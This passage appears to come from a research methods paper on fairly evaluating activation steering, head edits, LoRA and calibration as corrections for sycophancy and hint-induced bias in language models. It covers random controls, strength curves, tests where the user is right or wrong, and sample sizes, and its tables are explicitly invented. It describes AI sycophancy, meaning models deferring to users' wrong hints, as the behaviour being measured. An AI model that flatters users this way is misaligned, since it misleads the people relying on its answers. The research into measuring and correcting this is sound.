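Here $p$ and $p_{\text{edit}}$ are the next-token probabilities before and after the edit, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. Luo and colleagues adjust the strength of every direction until $\kappa$ is about 0.1, without looking at the target behaviour.

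They applied this to a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. On average, 320 random directions with the same $\kappa$ produced 26.5% of its effect. If they had compared it only with the unedited model, they would have credited the whole effect to the chosen direction. Raj (2026) used the same kind of control in four other models in *How Far Can You Steer?* and found almost no effect from random directions. Because the random effect varies, researchers have to measure it for each model and behaviour.

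A stricter control swaps the wanted and unwanted example in a random half of the pairs before computing the direction. But shuffling the labels this way may not remove the original direction. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means identical. They recommend reporting these similarities, since a real direction may fail to outperform shuffled ones only because they are nearly the same.

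A study that makes only a practical claim could leave out random controls, because they test whether the location matters.

### Remaining bias at equal accuracy

Most internal edits have an adjustable strength, and a stronger edit usually removes more bias and does more damage. The same strength value can also have different effects in different models. For one steering method discussed in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the tested strengths ranged from 3 to 4 in Mistral-7B and from 20 to 23 in Falcon-7B. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe losses of ability from steering but tested only one strength, so a weaker edit might have been usable.

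The following example, including all figures in the table, is invented to show how testing a correction at only one strength can mislead. A company's chat model answers four-option questions, and users sometimes add a hint such as "I think the answer is B". A researcher defines the remaining bias as the accuracy without a hint minus the accuracy with a wrong hint. Before any correction, accuracy is 70% without a hint and 42% with a wrong one, so the bias is 28 points.

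| Correction and strength | Remaining bias (points) | Accuracy without a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 70 |
| Head edit, weak | 17 | 70 |
| Head edit, medium | 9 | 69 |
| Head edit, strong | 3 | 62 |
| LoRA, half strength | 15 | 70 |
| LoRA, full strength | 7 | 69 |
| LoRA, one and a half times full strength | 4 | 67 |

A study that compared the strong head edit with full-strength LoRA would find that the edit leaves less bias, 3 points against 7. If the study used the weak edit instead, it would find that LoRA leaves ten points less bias. When both methods have 69% accuracy, LoRA leaves two points less bias. Plotting remaining bias against accuracy, with one curve for each method, shows all these comparisons at once.

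The curve also gives a simple rule for choosing a strength. If $A_m(s)$ and $B_m(s)$ are the accuracy and remaining bias of method $m$ at strength $s$, and $A_0$ is the unedited model's accuracy, the best result for a permitted loss $\varepsilon$ is

$$B_m^{*}(\varepsilon)=\min\big\{B_m(s)\;:\;A_0-A_m(s)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

Other corrections can have curves too. For LoRA, the researcher multiplies the trained add-on by a number. For calibration, the researcher can make a partial correction by dividing by the prior raised to a power between 0 and 1. A prompt has no such setting, but the researcher can apply it to a random share of the questions. Applying it to half of them gives, on average, the point halfway between the unedited model and the model prompted on every question.

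Raj applied a strict form of this rule to difference-in-means steering of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose the settings with the strongest effect among those unlikely to have lowered accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 points on any of three ability tests. He then repeated the measurements on new questions with those settings fixed. The average gain in the probability of the target answer was nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as during selection (0.125).

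The limits on lost accuracy held less reliably. With a one-point limit, 24 settings had a nonzero strength. On new questions, 23 of these still changed the behaviour, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both tests. Raj notes that some failures at one point may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, because the rule requires strong evidence that the loss is small.

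Tests that were not used to choose the settings showed further damage. At the settings chosen for a three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, although with only 64 problems, the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The final test should therefore include at least one ability that the accuracy curve does not measure.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) instead evaluates each method at one strength, chosen on separate data and then fixed. This is closer to practice, because a company would deploy one setting rather than a curve. Researchers can combine the two approaches by choosing the strength from the development curve, fixing it, and marking it on a curve drawn from the test questions. *FaithSteer-BENCH* also favours strengths whose neighbours do almost as well, which guards against choosing an isolated peak that arose by chance.

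### Informative cues and unfamiliar settings

A low bias score can hide over-correction. For example, weakening attention to users' remarks also removed most of the benefit of correct remarks. Luo and colleagues test for this with pairs of mirrored prompts about 64 facts. The user is wrong in one prompt of each pair and right in the other. They measured the effect of steering in two models, using both the scores of complete answer choices and the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations.

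Steering improved all four results when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the model do worse when the user was right, which suggests that it made the model more likely to disagree with the user rather than more accurate. Reporting only the cases where the user was wrong would have made all four results look like successes.

For other biases, the task determines when the cue is informative. A medical model should still use a patient's sex when it affects the diagnosis, and a judge model should still lower its score when a reviewer's note identifies a real error. In name-swapped hiring tests, there may be no case where the name should matter, so the researcher can instead check that the model still responds to relevant experience.

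Free text needs separate tests. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its programming and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. It agreed when the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, but refused when the same question had no options. With Luo and colleagues' mirrored prompts, steering did better in free text than on the scored measures. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite do worse on both scored measures when the user was right. In free text, however, human raters found that it raised the model's rate of correct facts by 17 points when the user was wrong and caused no loss when the user was right.

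If another language model grades the free text, people should check a sample of its grades. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to reach 0.80 on a measure of agreement with human ratings. It reached 0.56, so they did not rely on it for their main conclusions.

It is also useful to test the methods on other topics or in other languages. When Yang and colleagues moved from English to four other languages with Gemma-2-2B, the tailored prompt kept all of its overall gain, LoRA kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%. The steered concepts mostly still appeared, but for 11 of 13 methods the replies were less relevant to the question than in English, which measuring only the target behaviour would have missed. Braun and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that steering vectors that work in the original setting tend to work in others. They suggest a small test in a few contexts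 before a larger one, which is sensible even if steering vectors transfer less well than they report.

Averages can also hide harm to individual cases. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) finds that steering vectors built with each of seven kinds of prompt had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. A study should therefore report how many answers each correction fixed and how many it made worse.

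### How many test questions

A paired test also needs these counts. When two corrections are tested on the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which is more accurate. The standard method is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues describe in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). For the same difference in accuracy, the test needs fewer questions when the two corrections agree more often.

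Let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one correction is right, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy that the researcher wants to detect. Connor's formula from 1987, which *McNemar 2 sided* provides as computer code, gives the number of questions as

$$N=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{d}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{d-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^{2}.$$

At the 5% significance level, the first $z$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the second is 0.84. With $d=0.20$ and $\delta=0.05$,

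$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.20}+0.84\sqrt{0.1975}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 625 .$$

The two corrections would then disagree on about 125 questions, with one right on 78 of them and the other on 47. For a 10-point difference,

$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.20}+0.84\sqrt{0.19}}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 155 .$$

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy test apparently had 164 questions, so at this rate of disagreement it could detect a 10-point difference in final accuracy but would usually miss a 5-point one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering* used 50 prompts per task, which would be enough to detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

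Testing both methods on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. With separate samples, the researcher would need about 1,370 questions for each method to distinguish 70% from 65%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction on a public leaderboard, where the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. He also warns that a common shortcut for adapting that formula to paired data gives only about half the number required.

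Other features of a study increase the number. Comparing an edit with five rivals creates five chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% level by five corrects for this and raises the requirement from 625 to about 930. Related questions also carry less information than independent ones, for example when a study reuses the same résumé with many names. If a group of related questions has $m$ members on average and the paired differences within groups have correlation $\rho$, the requirement grows by a factor of

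$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

Using ten versions of each résumé would nearly double the required sample size if results for versions of the same résumé had a correlation of 0.1. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621 after he accounted for their subjects, because most of the gap between the two models came from a few subjects. When answers vary from run to run, sampling each question several times can reduce the noise, as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but it doesn't replace a varied set of questions.

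A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two corrections are equally good. If they disagree on 20% of 625 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points to either side of the measured difference. A researcher who wants to claim that deletion is as good as a head edit should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then report this interval.

### The invented example completed

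In the invented example, the researcher has 1,600 labelled questions and uses 300 for fitting, 300 for development and 1,000 for testing. Every correction gets 20 trials and may lose at most one point of accuracy on questions asked without a hint. The researcher then tests each question without a hint, with a wrong hint and with a right hint. The last column of the table averages the two columns before it to give the accuracy when half of users' hints are right.

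| Correction (invented results) | No hint | Wrong hint | Right hint | Users right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 42 | 92 | 67.0 |
| Best of 20 instructions | 70 | 55 | 88 | 71.5 |
| Deletion of the hint | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70.0 |
| Calibration | 70 | 58 | 80 | 69.0 |
| LoRA | 69 | 62 | 84 | 73.0 |
| Located heads edited | 69 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 |
| Random heads edited | 69 | 45 | 90 | 67.5 |
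| Located heads and instruction | 69 | 65 | 82 | 73.5 |

If a study compared only the head edit and the instruction, and only with wrong hints, the edit would win, 60% to 55%. But the instruction leads by eight points with right hints, and is slightly ahead when users are right half the time. With wrong hints, editing the located heads works clearly better than editing random ones, so the causal claim holds. However, LoRA does at least as well as the edit in every column.

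The best choice depends on how often users are right. Deletion is most accurate when they are right less than about 27% of the time, and the combination is best from there up to 60%. Between 60% and 76%, LoRA is narrowly ahead at first, then the instruction is. Above 76%, the unmodified model is best. Some of these leads are too small to trust, because a test with 1,000 questions and 20% disagreement can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more.

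### Cost and a minimum version

A fair comparison counts the compute needed both to prepare a correction and to use it. In the invented example, tuning each correction takes 18,000 model runs (20 trials on 300 development questions with three kinds of hint). After tuning, the head edit needs no extra calls, while deletion needs one call per answer to find the hint. If the company used an untuned detector, deletion would avoid the 18,000 tuning runs. Assuming every call takes the same compute, deletion would then use less in total than the edit until the company had processed at least 18,000 answers. The extra call also delays each answer, whereas the calibration runs can be done in advance.

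Published figures suggest that preparing an edit often takes modest computation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes and 40 GB of graphics memory to process 1,000 pairs of examples. Xu and colleagues needed about 100 model runs to find a strength for their judge-bias steering, but had to repeat the search for each direction and type of cue. Neither figure includes the work of labelling examples. Access to weights should be listed separately from computation, because a customer of a text-only service can't get it by paying for more computation.

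The main objection to the full protocol is that few research groups have the resources to run it. Tuning the seven corrections in the invented example takes 126,000 runs, and the final test adds 24,000. A study of five biases in four models would need about three million runs. Requiring the full protocol in every paper could discourage exploratory work and favour large laboratories. It could also push researchers towards multiple-choice tests, which take little compute but are a poor guide to free text.

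Researchers can save a good deal without giving up the comparison. Yang and colleagues ran their cheap tests on all 500 concepts and the expensive ones on a fixed subset of 50. A minimum version for a paper that recommends an edit could be:

1. Delete, mask or reorder the cue, and calibrate if the model provides probabilities.
2. Write ten instructions, choose one on 200 development questions and report the spread.
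3. Train one LoRA adapter with established settings on the examples used for the edit.
4. Test the edit and the adapter at three strengths each, and combine the edit with the chosen instruction.
5. Measure one unrelated ability, one case where the cue is informative and one unfamiliar prompt format.
6. Use about 625 new test questions, or about 155 if only a 10-point advantage would matter, and report the paired results with the costs.

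If the paper also claims to have found the right heads, it needs to test several random sets of heads from the same layers. This version is somewhat less precise, especially for LoRA, which is trained only once. But it includes the comparison with fine-tuning that all eleven bias studies counted above left out, and testing ten instructions on 200 questions takes only 2,000 runs for each kind of prompt. A group that can't run even this version can still publish the heads it found and leave the recommendation to a later study.
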